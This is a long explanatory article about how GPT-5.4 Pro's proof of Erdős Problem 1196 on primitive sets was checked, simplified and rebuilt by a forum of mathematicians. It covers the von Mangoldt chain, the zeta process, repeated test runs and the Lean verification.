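Start with an unknown weight w(q) ≥ 0 for each q > 1, and let C(n) be the sum of w(q) over the divisors q of n. A chain can then move from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n). The proof needs the mass that arrives at each m from above to be no larger than 1/(m log m), which means that

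$$\log m\sum_{q}\frac{w(q)}{q\,\log(mq)\,C(mq)}\le 1 .$$

C(mq) is the awkward term because, for most choices of w, it depends on the whole factorisation of mq. The sum then "has no reason to simplify", as the model put it. The obvious fix is to require C(n) = log n, so that the term depends only on the size of mq.

That requirement determines w completely. Taking n = 2 gives w(2) = log 2, and n = 3 gives w(3) = log 3. For n = 4, w(2) and w(4) must add up to log 4, so w(4) = log 2. For n = 6, w(2), w(3) and w(6) must add up to log 6. Since w(2) and w(3) already do, w(6) = 0. Continuing in this way produces the von Mangoldt function.

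The forum member called these reasons "rather ad hoc". A reader can follow them to arrive at the function, but they don't show that GPT-5.4 Pro found it this way.

### The shortened proof and the invariant weight

Scientific American reported that by late April, Lichtman and Tao had shortened the proof so that its main idea stood out. An eight-page note that organised the argument also circulated that spring. The paper's reference list does not include the note, and it is unclear whether the note was Lichtman and Tao's shortened version.

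This kind of rewriting is common on the site. Wouter van Doorn, one of its most active commenters, told Quanta Magazine that when he reads an idea from a language model, he tries to understand, simplify and generalise it. He thinks current systems are better at mathematics than he is, but that the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

Simplifying the proof of Problem 1196 began with recognizing the old and new arguments as two cases of one method. Lichtman pointed out on the forum that Erdős's 1935 proof already contains a Markov chain, the Mertens chain. This showed that the model had kept the principle that a chain meets a primitive set at most once, but had replaced the Mertens chain with a different one.

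Tao conjectured that the new chain has an exactly invariant weight close to 1/(n log n). He suggested starting from 1/(n log n), applying the chain's downward step repeatedly, and taking the limit.

It is not hard to see why this might work. Each repetition can only lower the weight, so the value at each n settles down. The danger is that it settles at 0. The first repetition lowers the weight at n by a share of about γ/log n, with γ again Euler's constant. The next reduction is about half as large, because the mass now comes from numbers whose logarithms are larger, and the one after that is half as large again. The total is

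$$\frac{\gamma}{\log n}\Bigl(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots\Bigr)=\frac{2\gamma}{\log n},$$

which is small for large n. George Lowther proved that an invariant weight does exist, according to Alexeev and colleagues. Will Sawin and Barreto then independently found the explicit formula given in the previous section, and it falls short of 1/(n log n) by the same 2γ/log n.

Proving that an invariant weight exists would not have been enough, because the chain has many of them. Sawin explained on the forum that one can put almost any starting weights on very large numbers and run the chain downward, and some features of the starting weights survive. For example, dividing a number without repeated prime factors never creates a repeated one, so there is an invariant weight that is zero on all other numbers. It is zero at 4, 8, 9 and 12, so it gives no bound for a primitive set made of multiples of 4.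 A useful weight has to stay close to 1/(n log n) at *every* large n, as the Sawin–Barreto weight does, because a primitive set could consist of the numbers where the weight is smallest.

### A random process behind the formula

The formula for this weight contains 1/ζ(s), and checking it by calculus does not explain why the zeta function appears. An explanation came from more AI-generated proofs. The research consultancy Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, and Tao noticed that two of the runs built their chains from random clocks. Participants in the forum discussion developed this idea into what the paper calls the *zeta process*.

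Give every prime p an endless list of clocks. Each clock rings once, at a random time, and the probability that it is still silent at time s is $p^{-s}$. At time s > 1, count how many clocks at the top of p's list are silent before the first one that has rung. Use that count as the exponent of p, do the same for every prime, and multiply the prime powers together. The result is a random whole number $Z_s$, and it equals n with probability

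$$\Pr(Z_s=n)=\frac{1}{\zeta(s)\,n^s}.$$

The factor 1/ζ(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, since the numbers 1/nˢ add up to ζ(s). As time passes, more clocks ring and the exponents can only fall, so $Z_s$ moves down through its own divisors.

Suppose the number is currently 12. The clocks that matter are the first two on the list for the prime 2 and the first on the list for 3. They ring at rates log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. If the second clock for 2 rings before the other two, the number drops to 6. If the first clock for 2 rings before the other two, the exponent of 2 goes from two to zero at once, and the number drops to 3. If the clock for 3 rings first, the number drops to 4. The von Mangoldt chain makes the same moves from 12, with the same probabilities. The second case shows why the chain sometimes divides by 4 in a single step.

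At any n, the process leaves at rate log n. So the probability that it passes through n at some time is

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{\log n}{\zeta(s)\,n^s}\,ds ,$$

and this is the Sawin–Barreto formula. Alexeev and colleagues note that the process was implicit in several of the Arb Research proofs. In this case the raw material for a human explanation was again AI output that had not made the point clear.

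### The flow version

A forum member's flow version removed probability from the proof. It also separated two roles of the von Mangoldt function, which gives each number exactly the right outflow and also makes the total flow across x about 1.

The paper states a general inequality based on this picture, and its authors credit GPT with suggesting the comment that led to it. Take any downward chain, any sub-invariant weight ν, and any collection S of numbers at which the chain does not stop. Then every primitive set A satisfies

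$$\sum_{a\in A\cap S}\nu(a)\le\sum_{n\in S}\nu(n)\,\Pr(\text{the next step from }n\text{ leaves }S).$$

A does not appear on the right-hand side. The theorem on Problem 1196 comes from taking S to be all numbers from x upwards, using the von Mangoldt chain and setting ν(n) = 1/(n log n). The right-hand side is then the mass that steps across x.

### Sothanaphan's sharper bound

GPT-5.4 Pro's bound left the constant in the O(1/log x) error unspecified. The invariant weight gives a constant of 2γ, and an estimate that Sothanaphan found with GPT halves this to γ. For sets of numbers above a million, this reduces the error term from 0.084 to 0.042. Sothanaphan is a software engineer and the forum's most prolific participant, according to Quanta Magazine. He had already used ChatGPT to write up the solution to Problem 728 in January.

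A more careful look at the first proof shows where such a constant can come from. That proof bounds the Erdős sum by the mass that lands below x:

$$f(A)\le\sum_{n<x}\frac1n\sum_{q\ge x/n}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log^2(nq)} .$$

The inner sum is 1/log x, with an error of at most a constant times 1/log² x. If every landing point n really had an error of that size, the errors would add up to something of order 1/log x and would swamp the constant. But most of them are much smaller. A sharper form of Mertens' theorem, which follows from the prime number theorem, says that

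$$\sum_{q\le y}\frac{\Lambda(q)}q=\log y-\gamma+\varepsilon(y),$$

where ε(y) tends to 0 quickly. The constant −γ drops out of the inner sum, because that sum depends only on how the left-hand side grows beyond x/n. What remains is an error governed by ε(x/n), which matters only when n is within a modest factor of x. The reciprocals of those n add up to a bounded amount, so all the errors together come to O(1/log² x).

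The main term is then the sum of 1/n for n below x, divided by log x. That sum is log x + γ, up to a negligible error, so the main term is 1 + γ/log x. The first proof therefore gives Sothanaphan's constant once its last two sums are estimated more carefully.

### What the rewriting changed

The main theorem in the May paper is the same bound that GPT-5.4 Pro gave in April. Given the standard estimates, its proof now takes about a page and makes clear which property of the set or the chain each step uses.

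When the mass crosses x and lands on the smaller numbers, each n receives a share of about 1/(n log x). If all the members of the primitive set are odd, the starting mass on even numbers is unnecessary. Every divisor of an odd number is odd, so mass that starts on odd numbers can land only on the odd numbers below x, whose reciprocals add up to about half of log x. The Erdős sum of a primitive set of large odd numbers is therefore at most about 1/2. The proof of Problem 1196, with fewer places for the mass to land, works in the same way for any collection that contains all the divisors of its members. Alexeev and colleagues include this more general bound as a remark, which again grew out of a comment that GPT suggested.

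## How did the forum discussion lead mathematicians to accept the proof?

Price called his post a "supposed" solution, and at first nobody had grounds to call it a confirmed one. Bloom's site carries a notice under every thread that nobody has verified the comments. Price could not check the argument, and Barreto, who saw its promise, was a second-year undergraduate, so someone who knew primitive sets had to read the proof closely. In the spring of 2026, such readers had reason to be wary.

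### The Christmas claim about Problem 333

Barreto had posted the claim about Problem 333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers, on Christmas morning 2025. He and Price believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own and that no human had solved before, but within hours it emerged that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reports that Barreto had used Aristotle, an AI system made by the start-up Harmonic, to translate the proof into Lean. Barreto admitted the mistake, and according to Quanta Magazine he wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice". He asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

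Nobody seems to have faulted the proof itself. The mistake was trusting the label "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. A Lean check cannot catch this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not who proved the result first.

Others ran into the same difficulty that winter. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems that the site listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Around the same time, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem. An earlier solution turned up for that one too, although Tao judged the model's proof "rather different". The same article describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata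 Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. Only one or two percent of those attempts had succeeded, but most people heard only about the successes.

Checking a claim also takes far longer than producing one. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI models can write something that looks convincing, and that finding out whether it contains a mistake then takes a lot of time. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors had AI write the proof, check it and write it up. "No human has read it", he said, and he expected no human would.

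Price was lucky with his timing, because a new claim in mid-April still had a fair chance of finding a reader. In a later post on the social network Mastodon, Tao counted nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions to Erdős problems waiting to be assessed, up from one or two at a time before the publicity around Problem 1196 and the release of GPT-5.5. It also helped that the argument was short and the problem had an obvious expert.

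### Who was able to judge it

Lichtman told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the related conjecture about the primes had been his "constant companion for the past four years". On X, he wrote that he had been thinking about Problem 1196 for seven years. He had often discussed the problem with James Maynard, his doctoral supervisor and a Fields medallist, and had consulted other specialists, including Carl Pomerance, Andrew Granville and Jacob Fox.

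This made a repeat of the Christmas mistake unlikely. No specialist had been following Problem 333. If there were a forgotten proof of the conjecture in Problem 1196, Lichtman, everyone he asked and two of the people who posed the problem would all have had to miss it. Alexeev and colleagues trace the conjecture through a survey that Erdős published in 1980 and an article by Sárközy that appeared in 1997 and again in 2013.

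Lichtman's earlier work also gives a quick test of whether the proof could be right. The bound of 1 is false for L-primitive sets, the looser class he defined using the largest prime factor. Any argument that would also prove the bound for L-primitive sets must therefore contain an error.

The set {3, 6} shows how the test works. It is not primitive, because 3 divides 6, but it is L-primitive. The Mertens chain, which always removes the largest prime factor, goes from 6 to 2 and never reaches 3, so it meets the set at most once. The von Mangoldt chain can go from 12 to 6 to 3, meeting the set twice. The central step of GPT-5.4 Pro's argument therefore fails for this L-primitive set, as it should. A proof that passes the test can still be wrong, but a specialist can apply the test in minutes, before checking any estimates.

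### From "is it right?" to "why does it work?"

Some steps in the first days have no firm date, and it is unclear who first confirmed the proof. Price ran the model on Monday 13 April. Experts were already discussing the meaning of the proof before a computer had certified it, since The Decoder quoted forum comments by Tao and Barreto while the Lean check was still under way. Barreto called the use of Markov chains a creative step that people had overlooked despite years of work on the problem.

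*21st Century Mathematics*, a blog post of 28 April 2026, dates both the Lean check and a simpler proof by Tao to within two days of the run. This timing is only a rough guide, because the post reports nearly the opposite of what happened in some later runs of the model.

After Barreto worked out an invariant weight for a variant of the chain, Tao replied that it would be interesting to see the model's reasoning. A forum member then posted a link to the chat in which the model had found the proof, and on 17 April another member continued that chat to ask the model where its idea came from. If the replies came in that order, participants took at most four days to go from a "supposed" solution to comparing its method with alternatives.

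By then, Tao was asking about the search that had led to the proof. He wanted to know where the von Mangoldt chain first appeared in it, and why the model had kept that idea while dropping so many others. These questions suggest that he had accepted the proof, since they would be of little interest if it were in doubt.

Participants also corrected one another, including Tao, who had suggested that earlier researchers took a poor first step by transferring the problem to a continuous setting. Another participant could not see where they had done this, since Erdős's 1935 argument and Lichtman's work both seemed to deal with whole numbers directly. The continuous calculation that did exist, an integral over k variables, estimates the Erdős sum for products of k primes more accurately than the Markov chain method can.

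Tao then restated his point that earlier arguments had kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones use all of its prime factors. Lichtman agreed and said he had long hoped to do this by adding one prime at a time.

Tao had also attributed an odd feature of Barreto's weight to one of the many paradoxes of probability. Sawin traced it instead to the way Barreto had adjusted the weight to get an explicit formula, and Tao accepted this explanation. Such exchanges are good evidence that people were reading the mathematics and not simply deferring to Tao, the best-known participant in the thread.

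### The experts' verdicts

Erdős spoke of "The Book", in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Lichtman wrote on X that GPT-5.4 Pro's argument was "a Book Proof of the result", as quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Lichtman said that when he mentioned the proof to Bloom, Bloom replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?"

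Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor", which is compatible with thinking highly of the idea in it. The forum's work consisted largely of separating that idea from the text. Lichtman also wrote on X that the proof looks strikingly compact in hindsight, although the construction is quite special among many similar ones.

Bloom's reply to Problem 1196 was only a short question, but it carries some weight because he had been quick to object to exaggeration. In October 2025, when people presented solutions that GPT-5 had found in old papers as if the model had solved the problems itself, Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation".

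Tao wrote on the forum that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently" revealed a tighter connection between the *anatomy of integers* and Markov processes than the literature had made explicit, though in retrospect he could see hints of it there. The anatomy of integers is the study of how many prime factors a typical number has and how large they are. Tao thought this connection would be a "meaningful contribution" that went well beyond the problem itself. He was more guarded with Scientific American, saying, "I think the jury is still out on the long-term significance."

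Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who has criticised the hype around AI in mathematics, was the least enthusiastic. He told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of the other AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. Litt disagreed with Lichtman about how much the proof is worth, but gave no sign of doubting that it is correct.

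### Why rebuilding a proof tests it better than praise

Forum participants rebuilt the proof from its main idea in several ways, and each version depends on somewhat different facts. Rebuilding a proof makes a gap much harder to overlook, because every step needs a reason. An expert who only reads a proof can admire it and still miss a gap, especially if the text is hard to read.

All of them share the identity for the von Mangoldt function and the fact that a primitive set meets a divisibility chain at most once, and anyone can check both in a few lines. The rest differs from version to version:

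| Version of the proof | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Downward chain with starting masses | Mertens' theorem on sums, and an inequality that prevents negative starting masses |
| Upward chain with an invariant weight | The formula for the weight, and the behaviour of ζ(s) near s = 1 |
| Flow network | Mertens' theorem on sums |
| Zeta process | Independent random clocks, and the behaviour of ζ(s) near s = 1 |

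The inequality for the starting masses is probably the most delicate step in the first version. If it had been wrong, that version would have failed, but the flow version would still have worked because it tolerates small errors in either direction. For the theorem to be false, each version would have to contain an undetected error.

Comparing the versions also helps check their formulas. A different calculation, using the zeta process, leads to the same integral that Sawin and Barreto had found for the invariant weight. An error in either calculation would very likely have made the two results disagree.

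One forum member went further and used the zeta process to recover facts that mathematicians had known for decades. The Hardy–Ramanujan theorem, for example, states that a typical large number n has about log log n different prime factors, which is only five or so for a number with a hundred digits. In the zeta process, the random number at time s = 1 + σ has a logarithm of about 1/σ on average when σ is small. The process leaves its current number n at rate log n, and nearly every departure removes exactly one of the different primes. If ω stands for the average number of different primes, then

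$$\frac{d\omega}{d\sigma}\approx-\frac1\sigma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega\approx\log\frac1\sigma .$$

The logarithm of the random number is typically of size 1/σ, so its double logarithm is about log(1/σ), and the two counts agree. If the process had left each number at twice the correct rate, the calculation would have predicted twice as many prime factors. The calculation also makes Tao's remark about the anatomy of integers somewhat more concrete, because it shows that the process behind the bound describes how prime factors are distributed.

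These tests have limits because the people who rebuilt the proof had all seen the original idea, so they could in principle have shared a misunderstanding, for instance about what the problem asks. Lichtman was unlikely to have misunderstood the problem, and the Lean check was a separate safeguard.

### Did the judges have a stake in the result?

Some online commenters objected that the experts praising the proof, naming Lichtman and Tao, stood to gain from the attention. They pointed to Math Inc., a start-up whose software translates mathematics into Lean. One thought an ethics commission should investigate. Similar questions arise about Barreto and Boris Alexeev, the first author of the May paper.

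Lichtman and Tao do have ties to Math Inc. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, Harrison Dahme of the venture capital firm Hack VC lists Lichtman among the company's team and writes that it is the only company Tao works with. Hack VC has invested in Math Inc., so Dahme's praise of its products is weak evidence, but he has no obvious reason to invent a team member. He does not describe the terms of Tao's involvement.

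Lichtman's connection with Math Inc. matters because the company's program Gauss produced the Lean version of the proof. Alexeev and colleagues credit Gauss in their acknowledgements, but they give only a Stanford address for Lichtman and do not mention his connection with the company.

Barreto said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder. Varsity had earlier described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic as actively courting him. He also alerted the experts and, according to Castelvecchi, ran Math Inc.'s software on the proof. The May paper still gives his address as Queens' College, Cambridge.

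Alexeev's tie to OpenAI is the easiest to confirm, since the paper lists his address as OpenAI, San Francisco. His Lean work in the paper concerns Problem 164, Erdős's conjecture about the primes. Price and Barreto received a smaller benefit. According to Scientific American, an unnamed AI researcher had given them their ChatGPT Pro subscriptions.

These interests are a good reason to discount the praise somewhat. Whether a proof belongs in "The Book" is a matter of taste, and a mathematician who works with an AI company may judge it generously. Lichtman also had reasons to be less generous, since the proof beat his own record and made the approach he had planned for years unnecessary, at least for this problem. But he also shared credit for the paper that followed.

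The objection is much weaker against the theorem, because Price posted the proof where anyone could look for errors, and many of the people who worked on it had no known ties. The online critics did not name Sawin or Lowther, who both worked on the invariant weight, or Gorodetsky, who knew the other half of the problem well from his 2024 work on products of k primes. Sawin and Gorodetsky also obtained analogous results for polynomials over finite fields and for permutations. Three of the paper's authors, Yanyang Li, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Quanyu Tang, list only university addresses.

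Math Inc.'s software wrote the Lean code for the machine check, but Lean itself is open-source, and anyone who distrusts the company can download the code and rerun the check.

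## Was the idea new, and was it luck?

GPT-5.4 Pro built its proof from known tools. Combinatorialists had long used random chains to bound families of sets, and number theorists had used the von Mangoldt function since the nineteenth century. No one has found earlier work that combined the two to study primitive sets.

It is hard to say how original that makes the proof, since most solutions to open problems combine existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. They add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. The closest earlier work to this proof is well documented, so readers can at least see what changed.

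### A random chain from 1966

Suppose someone wants to choose as many subsets of {1, 2, 3} as possible so that none contains another. A random chain starts with the whole set and loses one element at random at each step until nothing is left. It passes through each one-element and each two-element subset with probability 1/3. The chain meets at most one of the chosen subsets, so the probabilities of meeting them add up to at most 1, and at most three subsets can be chosen.

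The family {1, 2}, {3} has a total of only 2/3, although no other subset can be added to it. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with the primes 2, 3 and 5 turns the subsets into the divisors of 30, and this family into the primitive set {6, 5}.

For subsets of a set with N elements, the same argument gives

$$\sum_{S}\frac{1}{\binom{N}{|S|}}\le 1,$$

where S runs over the members of the family, |S| is the size of S, and the binomial coefficient counts the subsets of that size. This is the LYM inequality, which takes its name from David Lubell, Koichi Yamamoto and Lev Meshalkin. Lubell's one-page proof appeared in 1966, the year in which Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi posed their conjecture. Alexeev and colleagues describe their own arguments as generalisations of Lubell's.

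So the principle was available for as long as the problem was open, but a suitable chain on the whole numbers was missing. The whole numbers have no largest member to start from and no symmetry to determine the probabilities.

The obvious imitation of Lubell divides n by one of its different prime factors, each with equal probability. This doesn't work. If all larger numbers carry the target weight 1/(n log n), then n receives roughly

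$$\frac{\log\log n}{\omega(n)+1}$$

times its own target, where ω(n) is the number of different primes dividing n. A prime near a million would receive about one and a half times its target, while 510,510, the product of the first seven primes, would receive only about 0.4 times. The von Mangoldt chain avoids this dependence on the prime factors of n.

### Chains that number theorists used without naming them

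The equal-probability chain does have a use elsewhere. A commenter in Bloom's forum thread traced it to Ramaré's identity, a formula number theorists use to study multiplicative functions on short intervals, and concluded that Markov chains of this kind are "secretly present" in much of analytic number theory.

The Mertens chain in Erdős's 1935 argument is the most relevant example. Its downward steps are not random, so there was little reason to think of it as a Markov chain. If people had noticed that they were using one, they could have asked decades ago whether a different chain would do better.

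Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and other probabilists had come close to the idea in a different way, by studying random whole numbers whose prime factors are independent of one another. For a fixed s > 1, each prime p gets an independent random exponent that is at least k with probability $p^{-ks}$. The product of the resulting prime powers has the same distribution as the zeta process at time s. For s = 2, the product is 1 with probability 0.61 and 12 with probability 0.004. It tends to get larger as s gets closer to 1.

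This work treated one value of s at a time. The zeta process links the random numbers for all values of s into a single divisibility chain. A forum member credited that step to the AI proofs and the human analysis that followed. The same person had asked Google's Gemini to search the literature for precursors. Such a search can miss things, so it only moderately supports the claim that nobody had made the link before.

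The case for novelty is stronger for primitive sets themselves, because specialists knew that literature well. Alexeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since 1935. They could not find an explicit Markov chain with von Mangoldt weights applied to primitive sets in earlier work. This is a narrower claim than a new branch of mathematics, but it goes beyond retrieving a forgotten proof.

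### A wrong turn, but which one?

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard moves. He thought the problem might have been easier than expected and that there had been "some kind of mental block".

Tao blamed the transfer to a continuous setting, in a forum comment that heise online attributes to him. Another forum member, possibly Sawin, objected to this and wrote that Erdős's approach was in some sense "too discrete", because it divided the numbers into separate collections when it should have used functions on them, such as probabilities.

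For example, the two methods treat the number 60 differently when the primitive set is {4, 5, 6}. Erdős's method assigns 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 entirely to 4, because the prime factors of 60 in increasing order begin with 2 and 2. 5 and 6 also divide 60 but get no share of it. A von Mangoldt chain starting at 60 passes through 4 with probability 0.32, through 6 with probability 0.19 and through 5 with probability 0.18. It misses the set with probability 0.31.

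The objection seems right about Erdős's proof and those that built on it, while Tao's comment better fits Lichtman's plan for extending his own work. Either way, the model benefited from starting somewhere different from the specialists. Their starting point had produced every known upper bound for 90 years, though it's easy to call it a mistake now.

### What the published reasoning contains

Tao's view of the model's luck changed as more evidence came in. At first he compared the von Mangoldt chain with similar chains whose weights depend on repeated prime factors, and wrote in Bloom's thread that the model had been "lucky" to find the approach that worked. He wanted to know whether it had tried many similar approaches by brute force.

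Sawin replied that the chain works for a good reason, since a weight that depends only on a number's size can reproduce itself. But he suspected some luck in the discovery, because AI systems did not yet do well enough on similar problems for him to expect them to always find such things.

The conversation that Price shared includes a summary of the model's reasoning. Tao found that the model tried an LYM-style approach early on, looking for a random chain that would pass through each number with the desired probability. This is essentially how the final proof works. About halfway through, the model seemed to abandon this approach and try quite different ones, at one point searching for counterexamples. It then returned to the random chain, with weights closer to those of the Mertens chain.

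The summary does not include the von Mangoldt function. Tao called the process "quite chaotic", but added that a mathematician's early work on a problem can look much the same.

The missing function must have come up somewhere in the model's reasoning, because the proof depends on it. But the summary omits much of that reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the function came from a sudden guess, from solving an equation, or after many failed alternatives. One forum member regretted that mathematicians could not study the full record, and suggested that AI companies hide such records to keep competitors from training on them.

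### Why the model's own account settles little

GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote the questions that a forum member put to GPT-5.4 Pro on 17 April, and later summarised the answers. According to that summary, the successful idea survived because its defects were "more repairable" than those of its rivals. Each doubt led to a small check, which passed. Several attempts to fix a rival approach, based on the smallest prime factor, ran into the same shifted term. The summary describes the search as opportunistic, with some recurring themes but no overall plan.

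This account is plausible, but a capable reader could have written much of it from the finished proof and the published summary. Any correct version of the argument has to pass the checks that the model listed. The account would be evidence that the model remembered the search only if it included something that could be confirmed and wasn't already in the visible text. The model had no explanation for where the von Mangoldt function came from, which was the most important point.

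GPT-5.4 Thinking also cited OpenAI research suggesting that follow-up questions can bring out reasoning a model had not stated, especially if it still has access to its hidden reasoning. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 Pro still had that access four days later. Tao found the record "somewhat helpful" but inconclusive on the most important parts. He tentatively suggested that these models are still weak at developing strategy, and that there may have been no coherent story to recover.

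### Ten more runs

People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so the model might simply have tried many ideas until one worked. Tao therefore proposed giving Problem 1196 to further instances without internet access. He asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment in advance and report the result either way.

Arb Research then sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro. The thread contains no advance announcement. Gavin Leech of Arb Research supplied the run times, and a forum member posted them with the length of each output:

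| Run | Time | Output in bytes | Did the model claim a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | no |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | no |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | yes |

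Eight of the ten runs claimed a proof. In the other two, the model only judged the conjecture plausible. Leech suspected that a technical fault had cut run 8 short. All eight claimed proofs took less time than Price's run of about 80 minutes, and the two outputs without a proof were the longest.

If the model had only a one-in-ten chance of solving the problem, fewer than one in a million sets of ten attempts would produce eight or more successes. So Price did not need an exceptionally lucky run. The exact success rate is much less certain, because eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

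Those figures count claimed successes. Tao based his first assessment on a quick reading and did not present it as a line-by-line check. Alexeev and colleagues later called several of the outputs proofs of the theorem, which is better evidence, but they did not publish a verdict on each of the eight.

Arb Research had asked the model not to search the internet, a weaker safeguard than cutting off its access. But the outputs don't look like copies of the solution that was already online. Almost all of them used a random chain, and many called this the "Lubell method". None featured the von Mangoldt process that was prominent in Price's run or mentioned flow networks. Several reached the sharper inequality, in which the invariant weights ν_Λ of the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1.

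GPT-5.4 Pro turned to random chains in almost all of the eleven runs, which suggests that its choice of this general approach was not luck. The explicit von Mangoldt chain appeared in only one run and may well have been luck, but other routes led to the theorem without it. Another forum member saw this variety as a good sign, because an idea that still works after many small changes is more likely to be a real discovery.

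### How random clocks produce the same weight

The zeta process explains how these runs could arrive at ν_Λ without the von Mangoldt process. In runs 4 and 7, the model built its chain from random clocks attached to the prime factors, and the von Mangoldt probabilities follow from the clocks.

In the zeta process, a clock for the prime p is still silent at time s with probability $p^{-s}$. If it is silent at s, the chance that it rings during the next short interval ds is

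$$\frac{-\frac{d}{ds}\,p^{-s}}{p^{-s}}\,ds=\log p\;ds .$$

If $v_p(n)$ is the exponent of p in n, then n has $v_p(n)$ such clocks for p, each ringing at rate log p. When a clock rings, it removes some power of p from n. The clock's place in the list determines the power, so each possible power $p^j$ has exactly one clock. The rate log p is the value of the von Mangoldt function at $p^j$, so someone who starts with clocks doesn't have to choose these values.

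The integral for ν_Λ(n) adds up the probabilities that the process leaves n during each short interval. The total is the probability that the process ever visits n, because it never returns to a larger number and so can leave n only once. Replacing numbered steps with random clocks is a general trick, which a commenter in Bloom's thread traced to a 1968 paper by Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin.

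Several of the Arb Research proofs used a slightly different construction with a single random time $E_p$ for each prime. The exponent of p at time s is then the whole-number part of $E_p/s$. If $E_2$ = 3.5, for example, the exponent of 2 falls from 3 to 2 at s ≈ 1.17, to 1 at s = 1.75 and to 0 at s = 3.5. At any fixed time, this gives the same random numbers as the zeta process. But each exponent now falls by one at a time, so the chain cannot jump over the products of k primes. It passes through n with probability

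$$\int_1^\infty\frac{1}{\zeta(s)\,n^s}\sum_{p\mid n}\frac{v_p(n)\log p}{1-p^{-s}}\,ds .$$

Without the denominators $1-p^{-s}$, the inner sum would be log n and the integral would be ν_Λ(n). The denominators are less than 1, so this chain visits every n > 1 with a higher probability than the zeta process does. The difference is tiny for a large prime, but the probability nearly doubles for a large power of 2.

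The bound for primitive sets is therefore slightly stronger than the one with ν_Λ, and it is exact for the set of all primes, since the primes' probabilities add up to 1. However, its weight depends on the prime factors of n and is messier to use.

The clocks also connect the proof with older work by Arratia and others. When n is large, each step of the zeta process removes a nearly uniform random share of log n. This is like breaking a stick at a random point, setting one piece aside, and repeating with the rest. By a theorem of Patrick Billingsley, the pieces have the same relative lengths as the logarithms of the prime factors of a typical large number.

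A forum member sketched a new proof of a weak form of that theorem. Similar reasoning recovers a result of Karl Dickman, which implies that a large random n has probability 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, of having no prime factor above √n. These derivations show how close the main idea in the proof of Problem 1196 was to well-known mathematics, but they don't make the proof more original, because the theorems were old.

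### The problem was chosen after it fell

The ten runs address survivor bias among attempts at this one problem, but they are much less informative about survivor bias among problems, because Arb Research tested Problem 1196 after Price had already succeeded with it. A model should be expected to succeed more often on a problem it has already solved than on one picked at random.

In Ivanisvili and Seven's database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, only one or two percent had succeeded. If every attempt at every problem had the same small chance, Arb Research would probably have obtained no proofs. It obtained eight, which suggests that success depends heavily on the problem. A model may solve a few open problems nearly every time and almost always fail on the rest, and in April nobody knew whether Problem 1196 was one of those few.

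Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because people rarely disclose how many problems an AI system has failed to solve. To address this, they chose a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems in August 2026, before testing any model on them. Each of five AI systems got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

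That result can't be compared directly with eight out of ten. Bloom chose problems that looked especially difficult and interesting, and the systems had to write their proofs in Lean, so a correct argument that a model could not translate into Lean would have counted as a failure. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, including solutions from outside the test and any found without AI.

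## What did the Lean verification establish?

By late April 2026, Math Inc.'s program Gauss had written a proof of the theorem in Lean, and a computer had checked every step of it. The experts on the forum were already treating the theorem as proved and discussing why the method worked. The Lean proof ruled out the remaining possibility that they had all overlooked the same error, provided that the statement in the code means the same as the conjecture, which Lean cannot check.

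### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as a piece of data. For example, "3 divides 12" means that 12 = 3 × c for some whole number c, so a proof consists of the number 4 and a calculation showing that 12 = 3 × 4. The proof of a general rule works like a program. One such rule is that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. Its proof takes proofs of the two assumptions, which supply numbers r and s with b = a × r and c = b × s, and returns the number r × s with a calculation showing that c = a × (r × s).

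People and AI systems rarely write out all this data. They write short commands, and Lean's other components work out the details. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks that every piece of the finished proof fits the statement it is supposed to prove. Bugs in the programs that search for a proof do no harm, because the kernel rejects a wrong step wherever it came from. People can therefore trust Gauss's result without knowing how Gauss found the proof. This matters because Gauss is, according to *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a closed commercial product whose design outsiders know nothing about.

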